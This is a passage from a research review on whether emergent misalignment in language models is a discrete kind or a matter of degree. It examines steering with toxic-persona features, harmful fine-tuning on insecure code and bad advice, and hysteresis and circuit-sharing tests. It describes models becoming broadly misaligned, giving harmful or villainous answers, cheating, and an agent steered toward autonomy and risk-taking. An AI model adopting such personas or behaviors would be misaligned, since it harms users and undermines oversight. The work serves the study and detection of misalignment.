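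Training should also move models along this direction gradually. When the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, its loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training changes a model in small steps that reduce the loss, so each batch of wrong answers should strengthen the feature a little, and none of these steps requires the model to cross a boundary.

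Someone who thinks misalignment comes in kinds can question the intermediate readings, because each one is an average over many tokens and 44 questions. A moderate average could mean that the toxic persona feature is moderately active everywhere, or that it is fully active in a few places and inactive elsewhere. The autoencoder adds to the ambiguity because it keeps only the 64 most active features at each token and sets the rest to zero. The average can therefore rise just because the toxic persona feature is in the top 64 at more tokens. Plotting the feature's values token by token would show which explanation is right.

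The mixtures have a different weakness. The researchers chose proportions of bad data along a continuum, so a graded series of models isn't surprising. Similarly, two kinds of prompt produced two clusters in the sleeper-agent probes. We don't yet know whether models trained for ordinary purposes also fill the range. The cheating model is better evidence because the researchers did not make it by diluting a bad dataset.

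Even if misalignment varies by degree, it probably doesn't vary along one scale. Steering with the toxic persona feature made models recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. The fine-tuned models had different mixtures of bad behaviors, and no mixture matched the effect of any single feature. Some copies trained on human-written answers gave harmful, often garbled replies even though the toxic persona feature's activation hardly rose.

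The choice of feature also depends on how one searches. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), two members of the original team, point out that the features that change most during fine-tuning need not be the ones that cause the behavior. They instead estimated how much each feature contributed to a misaligned answer compared with an aligned answer to the same prompt. The top-ranked feature, which they call "provocative", is most active on heated political argument. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent. It was also the best feature for making a model validate users' beliefs when it shouldn't, increasing that behavior by 40 percent.

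Different directions can produce nearly the same effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a direction built to control sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever they say, with directions for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Other researchers had extracted the role directions without sycophancy in mind, and they were almost at right angles to the sycophancy direction. Yet three of them achieved, on average, 68 percent of its effect in a Gemma model and 98 percent in a Qwen model. Random directions of the same size also made the Qwen model less sycophantic on average. A smooth response to one direction is therefore poor evidence that the direction is the scale on which the trait varies.

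### Continuity is built into the intervention

The main objection to inferring a continuum from steering is that steering would produce a smooth curve in almost any case. Activations are lists of real numbers, so a researcher can multiply any direction by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 and add the result to them. An ordinary transformer then applies continuous functions, so for a given text, the probability of each possible next word must change continuously with the amount added. This would hold even for a model with a perfect backdoor, because a researcher could add a tenth of the feature that switches its behavior instead of all of it.

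Steering is evidence about the structure of misalignment only if models also occupy, on their own, the intermediate states that steering produces. Each pixel in a digital photograph is a number, so anyone can similarly blend a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog in steps of 1 percent. The resulting series is smooth, but it isn't evidence that there are animals halfway between cats and dogs.

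Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that a steered activation almost surely doesn't exactly match any activation that a prompt could produce in the same model. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the possible prompts are countable, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position. These activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and the chance that adding a steering vector to one point lands exactly on another is zero. Even a vector designed to match a natural activation at one token will almost surely fail to match one at the next.

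But this result is about exact matches. Even after a push of one part in a billion, the state would match no natural activation, though nobody would call it unnatural in any important way. The theorem also covers only different prompts given to one model, and a fine-tuned model has different weights, so it may reach states that no prompt could produce in the original. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a continuum of misaligned models, but it does mean we can't assume that a steered state occurs naturally.

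The size of the steering vector is more informative. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave two models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. In some prompts they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, then used steering to restore the correct behavior. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the median difference between activations on shuffled and correct prompts in the Qwen model, and 26 times as large in the Llama model. When the researchers shrank the vectors to the size of that difference, the vectors had little effect.

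Shih and colleagues also replaced the activation at the steering layer alone with the one from the correct prompt, which had less than 2 percent of the effect of replacing the activations at that layer and all later layers. So steering had produced the right answers without recreating the state that normally leads to them. They chose these two cases because steering worked well in them, and the tasks had nothing to do with misalignment, so the figures may not carry over to GPT-4o. The doses in the OpenAI experiments are given as fractions of the typical length of an activation, so we can't tell from them how the doses compare with the shift that harmful fine-tuning causes along the same direction.

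The effect of steering depends on the route through activation space as well as the distance. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares adding a direction in a straight line with following the curved region where natural activations lie. The curved route gave outputs that resembled those of an unsteered model, while the straight route gave outputs far from them. *Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly explains the decline in quality under strong steering by assuming that later layers become less reliable as activations leave that region. So even if behavior changes smoothly along a straight line, the line may pass through states that no model occupies without steering. Incoherent answers halfway along the line don't prove that there is a gap either, because a curved route between the same endpoints might pass through natural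 states all the way.

### A two-valued concept and a continuous belief

A smooth internal change can also produce an abrupt change in behavior. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account of how this happens. They treat a language model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a psychopath". Steering changes the model's initial belief in the concept, and examples in the prompt provide evidence for it. In slightly different notation, their formula is

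log[p / (1 − p)] = am + b + γN^(1−d)

Here p is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The left side is the log-odds of the behavior, which is zero when p is 50 percent. The constant b is the log-odds without steering or examples, while a and γ set how much each of these counts. The constant d makes each additional example count for less than the one before. Solving for p gives a sigmoid:

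p = 1 / (1 + e^−(am + b + γN^(1−d)))

For example, suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and d = 0.5, and the prompt contains four examples. The square root of 4 is 2, so the log-odds are 2m − 4.

| Steering strength (m) | Log-odds | Probability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% |

Every step adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the first step raises the probability by only 10 points, while each of the two steps around the midpoint raises it by 38 points. Someone who sees only the behavior might conclude that something switched inside the model between strengths 1 and 3.

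Steering and examples can also substitute for each other. This imaginary model needs 36 examples to reach 50 percent with no steering, 16 at a steering strength of 1, and 4 at a strength of 2. A user who adds a few examples to a long prompt might therefore see no effect in one model and a large effect in another whose starting belief is only slightly different.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed the model statements and asked whether it would say them, after a prompt containing up to 128 example answers that fit a persona. The five personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They fitted the formula's constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across personas.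 They also used the formula to predict how many examples would raise the probability of an answer that fit the persona above 50 percent, with a correlation of 0.97. They also tested a Qwen model and a Gemma model, and a task that swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

In this account, the concept has two values, because the model either answers as the persona or doesn't, but the model's belief is continuous. If misalignment works like this, people who say it comes in kinds may be thinking of the concept, and people who say it comes in degrees may be thinking of the belief. The curve is steepest at the 50 percent point, but the formula contains no boundary between two sorts of internal state.

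The researchers assumed from the start that the concept has two values and mostly used questions with two possible answers, so the close fit is not evidence for that assumption. They list the restriction to binary concepts as a limitation. A model might instead be selecting among several personas, including a sarcastic one and a toxic one, as the ten features in GPT-4o suggest.

The formula also fits averages over many questions better than it fits individual ones, so a smooth average could hide an abrupt flip on each question, as with the blended triggers. It holds only over a limited range of doses, and the effect becomes inconsistent when steering is very strong. In at least one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

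### Responses that are not smooth

Steering a much larger model produced several different shapes of response. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, toward five traits that matter for AI agents: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. Each test gave the agent 50 tasks and tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user for help. Without steering, the agent mostly asked for help, and it used no tool on 38 percent of the tasks.

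Yap describes three patterns. Autonomy and deference rose smoothly and then collapsed. Eagerness to use tools seemed to jump to a new pattern of behavior after an unstable middle stage. For persistence and risk-taking, steering only suppressed behavior, and the agent asked for help less often but did nothing else instead. The table gives results for two of the traits, counting every tool call except requests for help as an action.

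| Steering strength | Autonomy: actions per task | Tool use: actions per task | Tool use: tasks with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 4.00 | 26% |

At a strength of 5, the agent that was steered toward autonomy stopped using tools. When an agent was steered toward tool use, it used no tool on more than half of the tasks at a strength of 2, but at 3 it searched the web compulsively, and searches made up 88 percent of its tool calls.

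Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a switch, but the evidence is thin. The jump appears in the share of tasks with no tool call, while the average number of actions rises at every step, so the same runs can look like a steep but steady increase. Three strengths above zero are too few to distinguish a jump between 2 and 3 from a fast, smooth rise. At a strength of 3, the added vector was also 12.8 times the typical size of the residual stream, so the compulsive searching may be a state that the model never enters without steering.

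This model's design could also produce real jumps for reasons unrelated to any trait. At each layer, the model sends every token to 8 of 256 specialized subnetworks, and a tiny change in the activation can change which 8 it uses. The argument that steering must produce a smooth curve therefore doesn't strictly apply to models of this type.

The shape of a curve also depends on what counts as the dose. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method with two settings, a scaling factor and the number of layers to steer. The effect on the model's activations reached its maximum almost at once as the scaling factor increased, but grew smoothly as the number of layers increased. The model and method were the same, so neither curve by itself shows whether the underlying property is categorical.

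### Basins in a continuous space

The best internal evidence for categories comes from an experiment on what later layers do with a steered activation. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, started from a natural activation, moved away from it in small steps, and passed each point through several layers. In some regions, which they call basins, the layers drew neighboring points together. In others, the layers pushed them apart. Two basins can have a ridge between them, so a continuous space can still contain distinct groups of states.

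In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found two basins along the direction that controls whether the model refuses a request, one containing activations from refusals and the other containing activations from helpful answers. They then asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its activations at later tokens also fell in the refusal basin without further steering.

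A second experiment suggests that basins affect what the model does. The researchers steered another Llama model from English into Chinese, choosing the dose for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the next basin. On text unlike that used to tune the fixed dose, the model's top choice was a non-Chinese token 6.6 percent of the time with this method, compared with 8.2 percent with the best fixed dose. This modest improvement is what one would expect if steering works by moving activations from one basin to another.

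On this view, there could be distinct categories even when the steering curve is smooth, because later layers pull each activation toward one basin or the other as the researcher steadily increases the steering strength. But Finlayson and colleagues also found ridges between randomly chosen pairs of natural activations, so there are far more than two basins. A ridge between refusing and complying may be no more significant than a ridge between two unrelated words. The refusal result rests on a few example prompts, and the researchers describe the work as largely exploratory. They did not look for basins along a direction for misalignment.

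### Steering results that would favor one side

A first step would be to look at individual answers at intermediate doses. A misalignment score of 30 percent could mean that the model gives many moderately bad answers, some of which fall past the cutoff, or that 30 percent of the answers are villainous and the rest are good. The first result would favor a continuum and the second a switch, although random choice of the first few words can also split the answers into two groups. The OpenAI researchers already have ratings from 1 to 5 for each answer, so they could check this without new experiments.

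A better test would compare steered models with unsteered, trained ones. Researchers could measure how far the toxic persona feature shifts in a model trained on, say, 10 percent bad advice, then steer the original model by the same amount. If the two models had similar activations in later layers and made similar mistakes, the intermediate dose would correspond to a state that training produces. Finding the same match at many doses, and with models that had become misaligned in different ways, would make a good case for a continuum. The categorical view would gain support if a large and varied collection of trained models left part of the range empty, particularly if that gap contained a higher ridge than is usual between natural activations.

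Researchers should also check that the model uses the altered state in later reasoning. Shih and colleagues did this with models they had trained to track a changing value by writing it down after every move. They changed the model's internal record of the value but left the written text unchanged. The main model then applied the next move to the altered value 80 percent of the time in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent after random changes of the same kind. To run an equivalent test for misalignment, researchers might steer an agent while it makes a plan, stop steering, and see whether its later decisions serve the plan's harmful purpose.

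Another possible sign of a category is hysteresis, in which a system switches at one point on the way up and at another on the way down. A steered transformer can't show hysteresis on a fixed piece of text, because its output depends only on the current dose, but it could over a conversation. A researcher could raise the dose turn by turn until the model becomes hostile, then lower it and see whether the hostility persists below the dose that started it. The hostile answers would still be in the conversation, though, and would count as evidence for the persona under the belief-dynamics formula. The researcher would therefore need to give the same conversation to an unsteered model. If that model became just as hostile, the text would explain the persistence, and the researcher wouldn't need to suppose that steering had left the model in a different kind of state.

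## Does harmful training push a model across a boundary or along a scale?

Steering can put a model into states it would never reach otherwise, but training changes the model itself. If misalignment is a distinct kind, a model trained on harmful data should at some point switch from one sort of internal state to another. If that kind has a single cause, as Meehl expected of categories, models that become misaligned on different data should share that cause. Studies of emergent misalignment have found weak evidence for a switch and better but incomplete evidence for a shared cause.

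### A reported turn at the onset of misalignment

The claim that misalignment arrives suddenly comes from experiments with an unusually small kind of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adjusts them:

W′ = W + sBA

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, and the rank is the number of columns in B and rows in A. At rank 1, A is a single vector that picks out one direction in the layer's input, and B is a single vector that sets the direction of what is added to the layer's output. These two vectors contain everything the model learns at that layer, so researchers can track how their directions change during training.

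In 2025, Turner and colleagues used a rank-1 adapter to make a model misaligned and reported a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime. The adapter's vector rotated abruptly, and the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each weight update, spiked. This description of their claim comes from *An Emergent Mirage*, in which Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the result.

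To find such a turn, they computed the cosine similarity between two differences, v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t), where v(t) is the adapter's vector at step t. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If the vector moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0), the differences are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and their cosine is −1. If the third point is (1, 1) instead, the path turns at a right angle and the cosine is 0. If the vector goes back to (0, 0), the cosine is 1. A sudden turn therefore appears as a spike above −1.

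### The replication

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and others trained on safe, then risky, then safe answers. They tested both a single rank-1 adapter and rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

They saw a spike in the cosine near step 200 of the first risky phase, but it did not recur. The later phases, whether safe training or renewed risky training, each had several peaks and troughs, both when the model was becoming more misaligned and when it was becoming less so. The spike also did not line up with the misalignment rate, though that comparison is loose because the spike comes from a rank-1 run and the misalignment rates come from a rank-32 run. Still, they report the same irregular drift in both settings, which makes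 it hard to treat one spike as the moment of change.

The behavior did change quickly. Misaligned answers became common soon after risky training began, and 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of them. The model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky training, as if the safe examples had put it in a state that was hard to reverse.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky training could make the realigned model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. OpenAI used different data when it quickly repaired a model trained on insecure code, so this result doesn't overturn that finding, but anyone who reports a fast recovery should check whether a difference in answer length explains it.

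The missing turn removes one piece of evidence for a switch, but it doesn't prove that the change was gradual. The fast change in behavior still needs an explanation.

### Misalignment as the training loss falls

Measures without a yes-or-no cutoff mostly show gradual change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi models on several harmful datasets and scored the harmlessness of their answers from 0 to 100. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell, so each halving of the loss lowered the score by about the same amount.

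We would expect that pattern if misalignment came in degrees. But the curve plots misalignment against loss, not time, so behavior could still change suddenly if the loss dropped suddenly. In some runs the loss fell quickly and then leveled off, which leaves little of the curve to inspect.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a second solution that fits the harmful data equally well without broad misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raise the rate to move the model out of its current solution. Then they searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other. The differences were small and shrank as the number of test answers grew, as would be expected from noise. If a boundary separates a narrow solution from a broad one, these schedules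 did not move the model across it.

Change may begin with the first weight update. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how strongly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct prefers a misaligned answer to an aligned one, on prompts unrelated to the training data:

M = average log p(misaligned answer) − average log p(aligned answer)

Nadaf calculated how the first update on insecure code would change M, and did the same for that code presented as teaching material. Both updates raised M, but the one without the teaching framing raised it more on 69 percent of 75 groups of prompts. The first-step effect on each group also predicted how far M moved for that group during training (correlation 0.77 to 0.80), and the relationship was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375.

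So M began rising at the start of fine-tuning rather than staying flat until a threshold and then jumping. However, much of this rise has little to do with misalignment. A first update on ordinary chat raised M more efficiently than one on insecure code, and the difference between insecure and educational code was only about 7 percent of the effect they shared. After 375 steps, a judge model found no more misalignment in the insecure-code models than in the educational-code ones. Nadaf's measurements therefore don't show that the misaligned part of the preference shift is gradual.

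### Telling a steep curve from a switch

In a single training run, a steep but continuous change can look identical to a switch. The difference is that a switch allows the model more than one stable state under the same conditions, while a continuous change allows only one.

Let u be the push toward misalignment, such as the share of harmful examples in the training data, shifted so that zero is the midpoint. Let x be how misaligned the model becomes. A steep curve has one x for each u, as in x = tanh(5u). A true switch has two stable values of x for some values of u. A standard example is

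dx/dt = u + x − x³

Here x changes until the right side is zero. When u is between about −0.385 and 0.385, x can settle at either of two values, depending on where it started. Below that range x can settle only at the low value, and above it only at the high one.

| Push (u) | Steep curve, in either direction | Switch, as u rises | Switch, as u falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.99 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
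| −0.2 | −0.76 | −1.09 | +0.88 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| +0.2 | +0.76 | −0.88 | +1.09 |
| +0.5 | +0.99 | +1.19 | +1.19 |

As u increases, the switch stays low at u = 0.2 and jumps at about 0.385. As u decreases, it stays high until about −0.385. This is hysteresis, and it would be better evidence of a boundary than a jump in the misalignment rate. A cutoff in the scoring rule can make a steep curve look like a jump, but it can't produce two different rates under the same push.

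Researchers could test a language model this way by training it on data with no harmful examples, raising the harmful share to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points, and then lowering it by the same steps. They would need to keep the model at each step until its misalignment stopped changing. If training at each step is too short, misalignment will lag behind the data in both directions, and the curves of misalignment against harmful share will differ on the way up and down even if there is no switch. Repeating the experiment with longer training at each step would show which is responsible, because a gap caused by lag would shrink while a gap caused by a switch would remain.

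Rao and colleagues chose their two training orders partly to look for hysteresis, but their data was always either all risky or all safe. Without intermediate mixtures, they could test whether earlier training still affected the model, but not whether its behavior switched at a different proportion of risky data when that proportion was rising than when it was falling. Other effects can also look like hysteresis. In their first result, the model resisted a second round of harmful training, but the length of the answers explained most of the effect.

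### A hysteresis test in preference training

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, ran part of such a test on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B along two paths that ended with β, a DPO setting, at 0.01. One path used 0.01 for 200 steps, and the other used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200.

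The models ended up different. Pollanen scored how strongly each model favored correct answers, with a positive score if it did. Averaged over five pairs of runs, the logic score was +0.29 after the direct path and −0.12 after the detour, and the formatting score was −0.76 and −1.02, respectively. Resistance to sycophancy, the measure closest to misalignment, was −0.75 after the direct path and −1.71 after the detour, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.109).

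The comparison has the right form, since both models finished at the same setting and took the same test. But the detour was twice as long, and there was no 400-step run at 0.01 to show how much of the loss came from extra training alone. Pollanen also never approached 0.01 from below or took β through a full loop. The evidence therefore supports the view that the outcome depends on training history, but while a switch would produce that dependence, ordinary overtraining could too. The test also mostly measured capabilities, using three logic questions and four formatting tasks, with two more questions about sycophancy.

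Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preferences. In the usual derivation of DPO, however, β is the weight on staying close to the original model, so a larger β should let the model change less. This affects how to explain the result, but not the logic of comparing two paths to the same setting.

Whether a jump occurs may depend on the model. When Pollanen trained fresh copies at 13 values of β, Mistral's logic score changed sign within a narrow range of β, and different random seeds could give opposite signs at the same β. Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly under the same training recipe.

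### Convergence on one direction

Hysteresis concerns the path of a single model. If misalignment is a category with one cause, the same internal cause should also appear in all separately trained misaligned models.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment, which can be used to control misaligned behavior. They also found a narrow solution, in which a model learns the harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. To reach it, they added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one set of output probabilities differs from another.

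The general solution had a lower training loss than the narrow one and was more robust to perturbations. It also had more influence on how the model handles text like its pretraining data. These advantages would explain why separate runs reach the same solution, and why Zhang and colleagues found no alternative when they changed the learning rate. Having two solutions fits the categorical view better, but there could still be a continuous range of mixtures between them.

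The convergence is clearest when the training data is similar. Nadaf compared three published adapters for Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. After Nadaf removed a component common to all three, their internal shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters treated the same way.

However, all three datasets consist of people asking for advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to other formats. In an Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.04. Format accounts for part of this difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code with the same content, the resulting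 direction in a Qwen model had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment, while removing that model's own direction reduced it. If misalignment had the same cause in the same place in both models, either removal should have reduced it.

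Li and colleagues also found that misalignment weakens with distance from the training data. They took 822 chat prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and measured each one's distance from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which smooths out differences between individual prompts. Even so, the gradient is hard to reconcile with a complete switch to an evil persona. Models given an evil persona through a prompt did not show this gradient.

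### How a cosine can mislead

A high cosine can also come from something the models share that isn't misalignment. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although their second entries have opposite signs. If activations of every sort vary about ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, we can divide the first entry by 10, which leaves (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. This kind of rescaling is called whitening.

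Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, applied it to Qwen2.5-32B models trained on insecure code and on the same three kinds of advice. They define a model's persona direction as the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The directions from financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after. The largest whitened cosine between directions from different datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice. By comparison, directions from separate training runs on the same code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

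Nadaf finds that models trained on financial and sports advice change in nearly the same way, while Drake and Eberstadt find that the changes barely overlap. The models differ in size, and Nadaf used adapters while Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on the advice data. The two teams also corrected the cosines differently, one by subtracting a common component and the other by rescaling. We can't tell which of these differences matters until someone applies both corrections to the same models.

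### Moving a direction into another model

Intervening on a model's activations gives better evidence of a shared cause than measuring the cosine similarity between directions. Drake and Eberstadt took the persona direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.83 percent of answers misaligned, averaged over three training runs, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. They left out a fourth run because only one of its source model's 251 coherent answers was misaligned, which was too few to define a direction.

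The recipient had not trained on the harmful data, so its response must come from something already in it. But the effect is small, and a transplant is a form of steering, so it has the same limits. It shows that two related models respond to a direction in the same way, but it doesn't show that the recipient belongs to a misaligned kind.

Drake and Eberstadt also ablated directions in a model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own persona direction cut misalignment from about 21 percent to 10 percent, while ablating a random direction left it near 22 percent. Ablating the direction taken from the insecure-code model did not remove the behavior, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found in Olmo. In Nadaf's experiments, ablation also reduced misalignment only partly: removing four persona directions from a finished model eliminated only 36 percent of it.

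Steering a model away from its persona direction during training can make it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt did this to a 7-billion-parameter model while training it on bad medical advice, then tested it without steering. Misalignment rose from about 24 percent to 50 percent, and it increased in all three training runs. When they steered along random directions instead, misalignment was between 15.5 and 19.4 percent.

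Their explanation is that training compensated for the steering. Suppose reproducing the bad advice requires a value of 3 along the direction, and the steering subtracts 4. Training will then raise the value to 7, and it will stay at 7 when the steering stops. On this account, training can increase the value past its usual level, which fits a scale better than an on/off state.

Nadaf got the opposite result by setting the model's values along the persona directions to zero throughout training instead of subtracting a fixed amount, so there was nothing to compensate for. Misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character, not just its broad misalignment.

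### The same attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether misaligned models use the same internal parts. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the medical, financial and sports datasets, and found a misalignment direction in each. Then they copied the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned model into the original model, and measured how far this moved the original's layer 23 activations toward the misalignment direction.

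Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three models. If each model's top five were drawn at random from the 368 candidates, the expected number common to all three would be about 0.001.

They then did the opposite, replacing each model's top five heads with the original model's versions while it answered questions.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
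|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of the three common heads from one misaligned model to another, they recovered 59 to 119 percent of the effect of the second model's own heads. This test measured which of two prepared answers a model preferred, and they did not repeat it with answers the model generated.

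The overlap is less surprising than the random-draw figure suggests, because all three models started from the same weights and a head that strongly affects layer 23 might rank high after any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads of a model trained on good medical advice would show whether the overlap is specific to misalignment, but Haseeb and Tahir used their benign model only to check the effect of replacing heads. They also built all three directions from the same pairs of answers, written by the medical model, which would tend to make the directions agree. The replacement results come from only nine prompts and one training run per dataset.

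### What each kind of sharing proves

A shared direction is the weakest evidence of a common cause, because it may reflect a common style, such as giving short and confident advice. The results with reformatted data suggest that style matters a good deal. A shared location is somewhat better evidence because it narrows down where the cause could be, but a head can have different functions in different models. The most convincing evidence is a shared function, where a part from one model does the same thing in another. Haseeb and Tahir have some evidence of shared function for advice models with the same parent. Between models trained on code and models trained on advice, the failed ablations count against a shared function.

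Models can also perform the same function through different mechanisms. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified sparse autoencoder features that control misalignment in a Llama model trained on bad financial advice. They then fine-tuned the model on six domains, penalizing any movement of those features in the harmful direction. With a strong penalty, misalignment fell by 93 percent on average, and the model still learned most of each harmful task. The same set of features therefore mattered in every domain. But misalignment could return after prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

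Vetter and colleagues also found a mixture of shared and separate causes. In all four of their models, harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. But in Gemma 2, steering with each of the three strongest features produced a different kind of misalignment. One led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to rigid rules about gender, and the third to calls for mass mobilization.

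A single shared cause of misalignment could vary in strength from model to model, so it would not be enough to make misalignment a category. The cause would also have to be either absent or fully present in nearly every model.

### One cause in different amounts

Drake and Eberstadt come closest to testing this. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code, either with adapters of different ranks or by updating all the weights. For each copy, they measured the cosine between the overall shift in its activations and the persona direction.

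| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The cosine and the misalignment rate fall together, so the adapter models look like points on a scale. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so it strengthens an existing persona that writes such code, while a larger adapter can learn the skill directly. Full training seems not to have strengthened the persona at all, since the misalignment rate never rose above 0.75 percent, even as the model learned to write insecure code.

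The full-training model's negative cosine reflects the training method more than the harmful data, because full training on secure code also gave a negative cosine. No adapter did, so the model could belong to a different group, but the sign is weak evidence that harmful data put it there. Full training doesn't generally prevent misalignment. Full training on bad medical advice produced misalignment in about 22 percent of answers, and OpenAI's full fine-tuning of GPT-4o on insecure code also produced broad misalignment.

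The table has one run per adapter rank, and another study with three runs per rank found a different pattern. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) trained a coding version of Qwen2.5-32B at 18 ranks from 2 to 512. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50 instead of falling steadily from rank 1. The rates were only around 2 percent, and most of the effect came from two questions. Other questions showed different patterns, which Cundy takes as a sign that several mechanisms may be involved.

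Model size raises the same issue. Drake and Eberstadt found little misalignment at any rank in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and they describe the effect as switching on sharply between 14 and 32 billion. With no results for sizes in between, the change could equally be a steep but continuous rise.

The narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues isolated is a better place to look for a boundary, because the broad alternative is known and researchers can continuously vary the KL penalty that keeps the misalignment narrow. They could start with a strong penalty, weaken it in small steps until the model becomes broadly misaligned, and then strengthen it again. If a barrier separates the two solutions, the model should stay broadly misaligned at penalty strengths that had earlier kept its misalignment narrow.

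## How can internal and behavioral structure disagree, and which should decide?

Even if such an experiment found a barrier inside a model, people who only test finished models might see no sign of it. Conversely, a population of models can split into two groups on a behavioral test even when the models have no internal boundary.

### A continuum inside, two groups outside

Let p be the probability that a model misbehaves on a test prompt, and let x be its log-odds. Steering and examples add to the log-odds in the belief-dynamics formula, so it is reasonable to expect models to differ smoothly on this scale. Suppose x follows a single bell curve across a large population of models, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.

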